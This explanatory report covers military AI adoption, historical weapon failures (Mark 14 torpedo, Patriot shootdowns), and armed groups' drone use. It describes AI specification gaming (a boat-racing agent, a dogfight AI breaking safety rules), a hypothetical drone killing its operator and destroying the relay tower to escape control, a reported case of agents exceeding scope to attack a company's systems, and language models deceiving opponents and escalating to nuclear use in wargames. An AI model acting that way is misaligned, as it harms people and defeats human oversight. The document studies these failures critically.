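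Replicator is the best test of American promises because its deadline has passed. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon would field several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep up with China. The programme had about $1 billion for the two years. By August 2025, according to press reports, it had delivered hundreds. Some were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control drones from different manufacturers. Late that year the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator.

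Hundreds of vehicles in two years is fast compared with the Pentagon's usual 12 years, but far short of what Hicks promised. Many of the vehicles were also not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. The Switchblade 600, for example, is a loitering munition whose operator chooses the target.

A cheaper drone, the LUCAS, did better. It is a long-range attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, sent it to the Middle East that December and used it against Iran on 28 February 2026. This is about as fast as any of the famous cases of rapid adoption, and the reasons were similar. Engineers copied a working design, and there was a war to use it in. As far as is publicly known, people choose the places it attacks.

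In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", presumably excluding older automatic guns such as the Phalanx. If that is true, the department's orders, offices and spending have so far produced widely used planning software and some cheap drones, but no new weapon that picks its own targets. The official may also have excluded secret programmes, but no public evidence contradicts the statement.

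Software is also likely to hold back the new command. CSIS found that each American service is building its own system to connect its forces, and that drone manufacturers sell control software that works only with their own drones. Buying more drones would make this problem worse. Career fields for people who work with robots may help more than the money. Vincent reports that, under the November memo, the services were due to receive instructions on these fields by 4 December. The air force took about nine years after its first Predator strike to create one for drone pilots.

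## What goes wrong when weapons are fielded before they are understood?

A weapon can become dangerous to its own side without a traitor or a malicious designer. Usually engineers tested it in conditions unlike war, crews trusted the tests, and nobody believed the people who reported failures. This can happen without AI, as it did in two of the best-documented cases, an American torpedo with no computer and an American missile system that ran on hand-written rules.

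### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It ran too deep, sometimes exploded before reaching its target, and often failed to explode when it hit. The navy took about two years to correct these faults, partly because each one hid the next.

A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure. On the Mark 14, engineers had moved the depth control towards the tail, where it did not react properly to depth. The naval station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure at a misleading point on the hull. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the navy's own history of its Bureau of Ordnance, the control and the recorder had exactly the same error, so each seemed to confirm the other. Newport occasionally got an independent measurement by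 firing torpedoes through nets. But nets shift in a current, so when the two measurements differed, the engineers trusted the recorder.

Practice firings made the problem harder to see. Practice torpedoes carried a liquid-filled head that emptied at the end of the run, so that the torpedo floated and crews could recover it. The bureau had increased the real explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, which made a war torpedo behave differently from the ones Newport tested. In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship so they wouldn't damage it, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938, destroyers practising off California found that half their torpedoes didn't work properly, and many came up with mud on their heads. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

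The magnetic exploder was supposed to sense how a ship's hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field and set off the charge beneath the ship, where the hull has no armour. In May 1926, a torpedo with this exploder sank an old submarine on the first shot. Newport never ran another destructive test before the war. One success proves very little, since an exploder that works half the time will pass a single test half the time. Newport would have needed 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a device that fails one time in ten. At about $10,000 a torpedo, the tests would have cost $290,000, about twice what the navy set aside to develop the Mark 14.

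The bureau also kept the exploder so secret that the fleet did not know it existed until 1941, and submarines carried a dummy version until then. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders, so the secrecy mainly kept American sailors from finding the faults.

Early in the war, the bureau advised crews to set these torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel. The torpedoes already ran about ten feet too deep, so they passed some 20 feet below the keel, often too far to explode or do much damage. The bureau first responded to complaints by blaming the submarine captains, according to Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, and the navy relieved several of them of command. Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes by June 1942, when Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood ordered his crews to fire some through nets. On 1 August the bureau told the fleet about the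 ten-foot error.

Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded early. Captains thought this happened to about 10% of their shots, while the bureau put it at no more than 2%. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, finally ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic feature in 1943. The bureau's history dates the order to 24 July, while Cox dates it to 24 June.

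Submarines then depended on the contact exploder, whose firing pin could jam when a torpedo struck hard, so a perfect shot, at a right angle to the hull, was the most likely to fail. On 24 July, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded. Tests at Pearl Harbor and in Chesapeake Bay found the cause, and a lighter pin with a stronger spring fixed it. Torpedo performance was almost uniformly good by January 1944.

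The bureau did have some favourable evidence. A report from the submarine command in mid-1943 listed only nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. But the records were unreliable. Cox says some captains disabled the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. The navy had refused captains' requests to switch off the device and had punished captains who missed. This gave them reasons to falsify the data the navy needed to find the fault. An army that blames drone operators for a classifier's mistakes could make its own records unreliable in the same way.

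Historians still argue about who was at fault. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* contends that new information requires substantially rewriting the usual account, in which the bureau was at fault. Other parts of the navy certainly made testing harder. The navy's chief offered the bureau an old destroyer as a target but prohibited the use of a live warhead.

Most of the Mark 14's faults protected the enemy, although early explosions also warned the enemy that a submarine was near. Some torpedoes endangered the crews that fired them more directly, by circling back. Cox knows of no American submarine lost to a circling Mark 14, but the *Tang* sank in October 1944 after one of its own torpedoes, a newer Mark 18, circled back and hit it. A weapon can therefore be hostile against orders without having anything that resembles intelligence.

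### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, traces the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when classification mistakes would have been a minor concern. The Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. After the Gulf War of 1991, the army was proud of the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles, came to rely on automatic mode, and cut the training and experience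 of the crews. Operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked, but according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), that information never reached the operators' training.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what followed. The battery's computer held criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Engineers had written the criteria broadly enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The battery then sent a coded radio query, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost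 power without alerting the crew. The battery could also have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

The Patriot's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen in what was actually a Tornado aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

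The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters because some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew made the decision to fire, which should trouble anyone who wants a human in the loop as a safeguard. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated system.

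After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before the Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone brought a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks it found the aircraft while searching for the nonexistent missile.

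Because of the new precaution, an order to bring a launcher to ready was now the last step before an automatic launch, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it. An army inquiry recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

Even so, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. It found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so an error rate of only about one in 20,000 friendly sorties was enough to produce two mistaken attacks. Those two attacks made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units.

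The same arithmetic applies to any weapon that searches for a few targets among many harmless objects. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a classifier as 99.9% accurate if it mistook one civilian car in 1,000 for a military vehicle. In a town with 10,000 civilian cars, it would make about ten such mistakes. If the town had only five military vehicles, most of the vehicles the weapon attacked would be civilian.

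After the second shootdown, the air force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the units to ask permission, though no more missiles came. Commanders who at first trust a weapon too much can thus become very reluctant to use it, which is the "trust gap" in Horowitz's model of how armed forces learn about technology.

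### What learned systems add

Investigators could read the Patriot's classification criteria, see why a descending Tornado met them, and recommend narrower ones. A trained classifier has no such list of criteria to correct, and it can make errors that testing does not reveal.

One reason an AI weapon may fail in the field is that it meets conditions absent from its training. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how accuracy can drop sharply after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. They also warn that improving a model's test results can make it less accurate elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a model on pictures from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting the model until it does well in those tests, it may get worse in the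 tropics, even though it was trained on tropical pictures, while its test results steadily improve.

Most of these examples are scenarios, but the American air force has described a real case. In December 2021, Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target-recognition program. It had learned to find a missile in pictures taken from an oblique angle. On pictures from another sensor, taken from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although it estimated its own accuracy at about 90%. An experiment is the right place to find such a failure. The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy, because an operator who sees "90%" on a screen has little reason to look again.

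An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts a test in which American engineers spent days training a detection system to recognise marines walking about. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed a moving box, but the system had learned what walking marines look like and failed to detect marines who disguised themselves or moved differently.

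More technical deceptions exploit the way a classifier adds up evidence. In the simplest case, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is a pixel's brightness, *w* is its weight, and a high score means "tank". An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by a tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the score. If there are *n* pixels and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by ε*nm*. With 100,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, it rises by 10, although no pixel has changed enough for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation for such altered images, called "adversarial examples", in 2014. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many have the same weakness.

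Physical objects are harder to disguise than digital pictures because the light and camera angle keep changing, but it can be done. In 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. On a battlefield, nets, decoys and smoke will probably remain more common, since they are cheap and require no knowledge of the enemy's software.

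Other faults come from the goal that engineers give a system. Many systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "specification gaming" for when a system finds an unexpected way to maximise its reward that follows its instructions but violates their intention. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

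In a contest organised by the Pentagon's research agency in August 2020, an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. It often won by firing its gun while flying straight at its opponent, an attack that air force training rules prohibit because the aircraft might collide. The AI fought this way because the simulation rewarded winning and gave little weight to returning home safely, which human pilots care a good deal about.

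The best-known story of this kind is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the American air force's head of AI testing and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission to attack, it killed the operator. After engineers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The air force had never run such a test, even in simulation.

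The story is therefore not evidence about any drone, but its reasoning holds under the assumptions that the drone earns points only for destroyed sites, treats the operator as an obstacle, and can attack him. A designer can remove the incentive to attack him by giving no points for a site destroyed without permission, because silencing the operator would then gain nothing. It is still difficult to think of every such loophole in advance.

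METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that during a test, AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope and attacked a real company's systems.

### Does a human check help?

A human check reduces errors only if the human's mistakes are largely independent of the machine's. If a classifier is wrong about one target in 100 and the operator catches nine of every ten errors, one error per 1,000 targets gets through. If the operator trusts the machine and catches only one error in 20, 9.5 per 1,000 get through, compared with 10 if there were no check. Newport had the same problem with its depth recorder, which had the same error as the torpedo and so could not reveal it.

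*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) measured this kind of trust among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

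As Horowitz said on the podcast, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much. Those with the least experience were only slightly inclined to reject its advice. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The sample was unusually large and international, but the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and whose mistakes could not kill anyone. Soldiers might check the advice more carefully because more is at stake, or less carefully because they are tired and have only a minute to do it.

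The Patriot crews may have resembled the participants who knew a little. According to Hawley, the army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, and crews believed they were ready for combat because they did well in routine drills. They had little practice with false alarms. Crews probably need to see their own system fail repeatedly in training much more than they need a course on AI.

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending to attack. More trust in the display might have saved the airliner. Operators therefore have to know when to doubt the machine, and teaching them simply to doubt it won't solve the problem.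 Hawley, who has studied such crews for more than 35 years, thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

### Language models in simulated crises

Automation bias matters more if the machine tends to recommend force. Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to test whether they tend to do this.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, from holding peace talks to launching a nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a start with no crisis.

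They scored each action for severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for leaving things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, even from the neutral start, and in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. One of its explanations was that many countries had nuclear weapons and it had them too, so it should use them.

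The scores are a matter of judgment, since one nuclear attack cancels out 30 acts of de-escalation, but the pattern does not depend entirely on them. The bigger limitation is that companies have replaced all five models, so the study is now useful mainly as history.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents in war, the rules sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

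At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or made a concession, even when it was losing, although some reduced the level of violence. The models also deceived each other by signalling restraint and then attacking. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the opponent back down. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a fixed end, but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

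These results show that such models can readily choose nuclear weapons, and that a small change in the rules can make a cautious model aggressive. This is enough to reject the claim that a model that is polite in office work will therefore be cautious in a crisis. But the 95% figure depends on a menu of options that one researcher wrote, so it is not the probability of nuclear war if AI were in charge. The 21 games also involved only three models, which makes them much closer to three independent observations than to 21. Another team should repeat the experiment with different rules, more peaceful options and newer models before anyone relies on the figure.

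A simulated crisis also leaves out most of what restrains real leaders. A model does not have to persuade a cabinet or bear the consequences. It may also have recognised the exercise as a game, in which players are supposed to try to win. Its training data includes novels and strategic theory as well as history, and this writing probably covers wars at greater length than crises that ended quietly.

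Wargames with human players are a useful comparison because they have some of the same faults. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of American Cold War wargames and found that experienced officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in a game. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models playing the experts' roles. The two groups broadly agreed, but they differed in many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models also failed to reproduce differences between people. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

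No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch weapons. A more realistic danger is that staff officers will ask one for options during a crisis and it will leave out backing down, so that the officers choose from a worse list. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI advice might make some decisions more rational, but they worry that leaders won't recognise its weaknesses. These include missing things that people grasp intuitively and being open to manipulation by an enemy.

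### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre compares automated armies with trading programs, which raises the fear of a "flash war" that machines would start or widen before anyone could intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour.

According to the two American regulators that investigated the flash crash, it began when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. This normally works, because high volume usually means there are many buyers. That afternoon, traders were already nervous, and high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one period of 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only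 about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

No program had malfunctioned. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares had traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing false orders to mislead other traders. American prosecutors said these orders had contributed to the crash.

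Armies would reproduce some of these conditions. They hide their software from each other, so nobody can test how two opposing systems will interact, and each army will try much harder than Sarao did to deceive its opponent. Armies also can't undo deaths the way an exchange can cancel trades.

Whether an incident spreads also depends on *k*, the average number of attacks that each attack provokes in reply. If *k* is 0.5, an incident that begins with one attack will die out after about two in total, including the first, however fast the machines are. If *k* is 1.5, the tenth round of replies alone will contain about 58 attacks. Speed determines whether people can step in before then. If each round takes a second, as it might in a cyber conflict, they have ten seconds. If each takes 20 minutes because missiles have to fly, they have more than three hours.

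The analogy with automated trading is therefore strongest for cyber operations, and for drones or missile defences that already face each other at close range, but much weaker for a war between distant countries. Programs can trade the same contract thousands of times a minute at almost no cost, but a launcher runs out of missiles. Leaders also have to decide whether to continue after the first exchange of fire. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan. India took two days to admit the mistake, and Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, did not fire back. The incident shows the value of having a person decide whether to retaliate, but it is only modest evidence of how leaders would behave in a crisis, because the missile killed nobody and the two countries were at peace.

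A flash war could plausibly start during a crisis, when two alert forces are close together. It seems unlikely to start without one while most automated weapons are defensive or wait for orders. In a crisis, machines might turn one mistaken shot into a battle that killed hundreds before either government understood what had happened. Leaders would then have to stop a war that many of their citizens wanted to continue. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter such a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already hacked its systems.

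Each army can reduce the danger by building limits into its own weapons. The selling program had no price below which it would stop, but a commander can cap the number of shots a weapon fires before a person must authorize more. Such a cap could lead to deaths in a real mass attack, so commanders will be tempted to set it high. It also needs testing with the crews who will use it, because the Patriot's commanders introduced a similar safeguard, the standby rule, after the Tornado was shot down, and a Patriot still shot down a second friendly aircraft.

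## How do armed groups acquire military technology, and how far have they got with drones?

Armed groups usually get their weapons from somebody else and rarely test them properly before using them. Insurgents, terrorists and drug cartels now attack with drones in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. No public evidence confirms that any of them has used a drone that chose its own target.

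### Four routes to a weapon

Most groups start by buying civilian goods. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, studied 21 Islamic State documents about drones, apparently from 2015. Eleven were equipment lists or purchase requests, and six were receipts or purchase forms. The documents suggest that the group was buying equipment more than developing weapons, though nobody knows how typical they are.

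Friendly governments can supply armed groups with technology that isn't sold commercially. Libya armed the Irish Republican Army, and Iran has given its allied groups far more support. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that Iran's network of armed groups took four decades of training, weapons and money to build.

Armed groups also capture weapons, but they can use only those they know how to operate. Iraq's prime minister said in 2015 that his forces had lost 2,300 Humvees when Islamic State took Mosul. Any fighter who could drive could use one. In April 2026 rebels in northern Mali briefly held an intact control station for the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish military drone, as Lyammouri and Milnes report in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (2026). A control station is of little use without aircraft, spare parts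 and a trained crew. States get much more out of captured weapons by copying them, as the United States did with the Iranian Shahed. Kempkey and colleagues relay a warning that Iran could copy captured American drones and pass the improvements on to its allies.

People who have been to war bring armed groups skills, such as how to keep attacking when the enemy adapts. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in Mali, says in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) that Ukrainians trained its members on a 30-day course in 2023. UN experts say that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches. However, Kempkey and colleagues cite a finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to join a plot at home, though plots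 that included them were more likely to kill people.

Horowitz's idea of adoption capacity, the money and reorganisation needed to adopt an innovation, explains fairly well which weapons spread to small groups. A shop-bought drone with a small bomb costs a few hundred dollars, and almost any armed group can use one without reorganising much. Fighter jets need mechanics, fuel depots and years of training, so hardly any group has kept one flying. Large drone attacks fall in between. When the FLA sent about 25 drones against a base at Gao in March 2026, it used 18 pilots, and Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that a team of about 54 people supported them. The estimate is rough because it relies on Ukrainian training data adjusted for African conditions, but it helps explain why no other group in the region has tried an attack of that size.

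### Islamic State around Mosul

In October 2016 Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone they were examining, which the Combating Terrorism Center counts as the group's first killing by drone. On 12 January 2017 the American military reported that the group was dropping munitions from small drones on Iraqi forces in Mosul (Rassler, al-\`Ubaydi and Mironova, *The Islamic State's Drone Documents*, 2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported in mid-February that the group had claimed more than 37 drone strikes since 3 February, and that Iraqi media had corroborated ten. Islamic State had good reason to exaggerate, but journalists in a besieged city will have missed some strikes.

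General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations, said that Iraqi troops nearly stopped advancing on a day when about 70 of the group's drones were in the air. The troops still retook Mosul in July 2017. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the drone threat peaked in spring 2017 and then shrank along with the rest of the organisation. Losing the city probably harmed the drone programme more than any device for shooting drones down.

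Islamic State's branches in West Africa are the main place to look for a revival. The branch around Lake Chad has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, mostly against the Nigerian army, according to figures Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained from ACLED, which records conflict events. In January 2026 another branch attacked the main air base in Niger's capital, Niamey, damaging at least three hangars and burning at least one helicopter. The role of drones in the attack is unclear. Serwat (2026) notes in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* that some reports mention only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades.

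Even the claim that this would be the branch's first drone attack in Niger is disputed. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, says the branch used exploding drones against an army position at Eknewan in May 2025, in an attack that killed 64 soldiers. Islamic State does not seem to have clearly improved on what it did in Mosul nearly ten years ago.

### The Houthis and Hezbollah

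Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, flew an Iranian-made drone over northern Israel in 2004, years before shops sold good camera drones. In October 2024 one of its drones killed four soldiers at an Israeli base. The Houthis, who have controlled Yemen's capital since 2014, also received help from Iran. UN investigators reported in 2018 that one of the Houthis' attack drones was virtually identical in design to an Iranian model. In July 2024 a Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv, more than 1,500 kilometres from Yemen and far beyond the range of the small drones that other groups buy.

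The Houthis have achieved more with such weapons than any other group described here. From late 2023 they attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles, drones and uncrewed boats. They sank several, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half as shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. Missiles, rather than drones, did much of this. The Houthis tax a large population and run a capital city, which gives them an adoption capacity closer to a small state's than to a cartel's.

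An armed group supplied by a state can lose that supply if the state needs the weapons itself or loses its delivery route. Iran has been fighting its own war since February 2026. It had already lost its land route to Hezbollah through Syria in December 2024, when rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew the Syrian government. Kempkey and colleagues cite reporting that HTS also had foreign help, with Ukraine sending it about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators. The same reporting says this aid played only a modest role, and HTS had been making drones since 2019.

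Judging by its record, Hezbollah remains one of the most capable groups. In July 2026, Lyammouri and Milnes wrote that the only groups outside the Sahel to have launched coordinated drone attacks on the scale of the one at Gao were Hezbollah, Hamas and opposition forces in Myanmar.

### Mexican cartels

Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. The American research centre NCITE found only 221 armed incidents from 2021 to 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026), whereas the ministry counted 600 between 2021 and the middle of 2023. NCITE relied on public information, and soldiers probably hear about attacks on remote villages that newspapers never report. The ministry's figures may therefore be closer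 to the truth, but nobody can extend them to 2026. Vanguardia's *164 drones del cártel han sido asegurados durante la administración de Sheinbaum* reports that the ministry says it has no record of how many drone attacks its forces have suffered.

Armed drone use has spread in Mexico. ACLED recorded it in 17 of the country's 32 states between 2021 and August 2026, according to Infobae's *Drones de cárteles en la frontera con EEUU* (2026).

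Few of these attacks kill anyone. Of NCITE's 221 incidents, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people. Mexico had well over 100,000 homicides in the same five years, so drones accounted for fewer than one in 1,000. Cartels have killed soldiers with drones, as the army first acknowledged in August 2024, but they more often attack civilians, village defence forces and rival gangs. Attacks that miss can still help a cartel by driving people out. CSIS reports that about 600 people fled the town of Nuevo Caracol in 2023 amid constant drone attacks. The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt, whose study Small Wars Journal summarises, thinks cartels use such attacks to show who controls a territory, and that films of them matter almost as much as the explosions.

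Cartels use most of their drones for purposes other than attack. The American homeland security secretary told Congress in November 2026 that his department had detected more than 30,000 suspicious drone flights along the Mexican border that year, and said that cartels use drones there to watch officers and smuggle drugs. In February, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera, the head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. The cartel has a dedicated drone unit but apparently did not use it in the fight. Henry Ziemer of CSIS, quoted in La Nación's *Cerca de 220 incidentes con drones del crimen organizado en cinco años*, thinks this suggests that cartels want to limit escalation, and says that a drone attack across the American border would provoke a ferocious response. The operation may also have been too sudden for the drone crews to respond.

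Kempkey and colleagues point out that the steep rise in these attacks came before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn how to fly attack drones. This training therefore can't have started the rise.

### The Sahel

In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt of Africa south of the Sahara, dropped two bombs from a drone on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites ACLED's count of fewer than ten armed drone attacks in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. Corey-Boulet and colleagues give ACLED's total for JNIM as 187 by mid-November 2026. Subtracting the earlier years leaves roughly 100 attacks in the first ten and a half months of 2026, so the number is still growing, but much more slowly. Lyammouri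 and Milnes found that JNIM had shown no new drone capability for over a year.

The FLA attacks less often but with more skill. Its attacks began in July 2024, about ten months after the Ukrainian course. Satellite pictures taken the day after its attack on Gao showed no major damage, though the attack had looked spectacular. The 18 pilots controlled the drones themselves, although reporters called it a swarm.

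The attacks of 25 April 2026 achieved much more. JNIM and the FLA struck several Malian cities at once, took the northern town of Kidal and killed the defence minister. *Héni Nsaibia on co-ordinated attacks by armed groups across Mali* (2026) calls this the country's most coordinated offensive in recent years. Drones hit some targets and guided fighters to others, according to Africanews' *Al-Qaeda-linked armed group JNIM releases propaganda video of Mali attack* (2026). But fighters on the ground took Kidal, with drones supporting them, and the FLA's own footage from the town shows only four drone strikes.

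Drones threaten parked aircraft and fuel depots, but Lyammouri and Milnes list fighter aircraft that respond quickly among the few proven answers to a combined drone and ground attack. Corey-Boulet and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that drones have robbed governments in the region of their superiority in the air.

How much Ukraine helped is also disputed. Its foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. But according to La Nouvelle Tribune, CNN reported in September that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA, and that one of them claimed to have helped take Kidal. No source directly connects JNIM with Ukrainian training. JNIM and the FLA have fought together, so skills may have passed between them, but this is a guess.

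### What would autonomy add?

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that armed groups have so far brought human skill out of war zones, not AI knowledge. They say Ukrainian units already use software that lets one person pick a target for several drones, which then coordinate the attack among themselves. They found no operational use, by anyone, of swarms that select and attack targets without human input. They consider the evidence that skills have spread strong, but their expectation that AI will spread too is an inference.

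Their conclusion fits the cases above, but it may be less certain than it sounds because video rarely shows whether a pilot or a program is steering a drone, as was true of Ukraine's drones. Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA operators "adjusting the lock" to hit a moving target a second time. This could mean that the drones carry tracking software like Ukraine's, or that the FLA has good pilots. Even with tracking software, a person would still choose the target. The disputed Kargu drones in Libya do not count against the conclusion either, because they belonged to a government's forces.

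The ICRC's broader definition treats a land mine as a crude autonomous weapon. Armed groups have used autonomous weapons in that sense for decades, by laying mines and victim-triggered bombs. But there is no verified case of an armed group sending out a weapon that searches for someone to attack.

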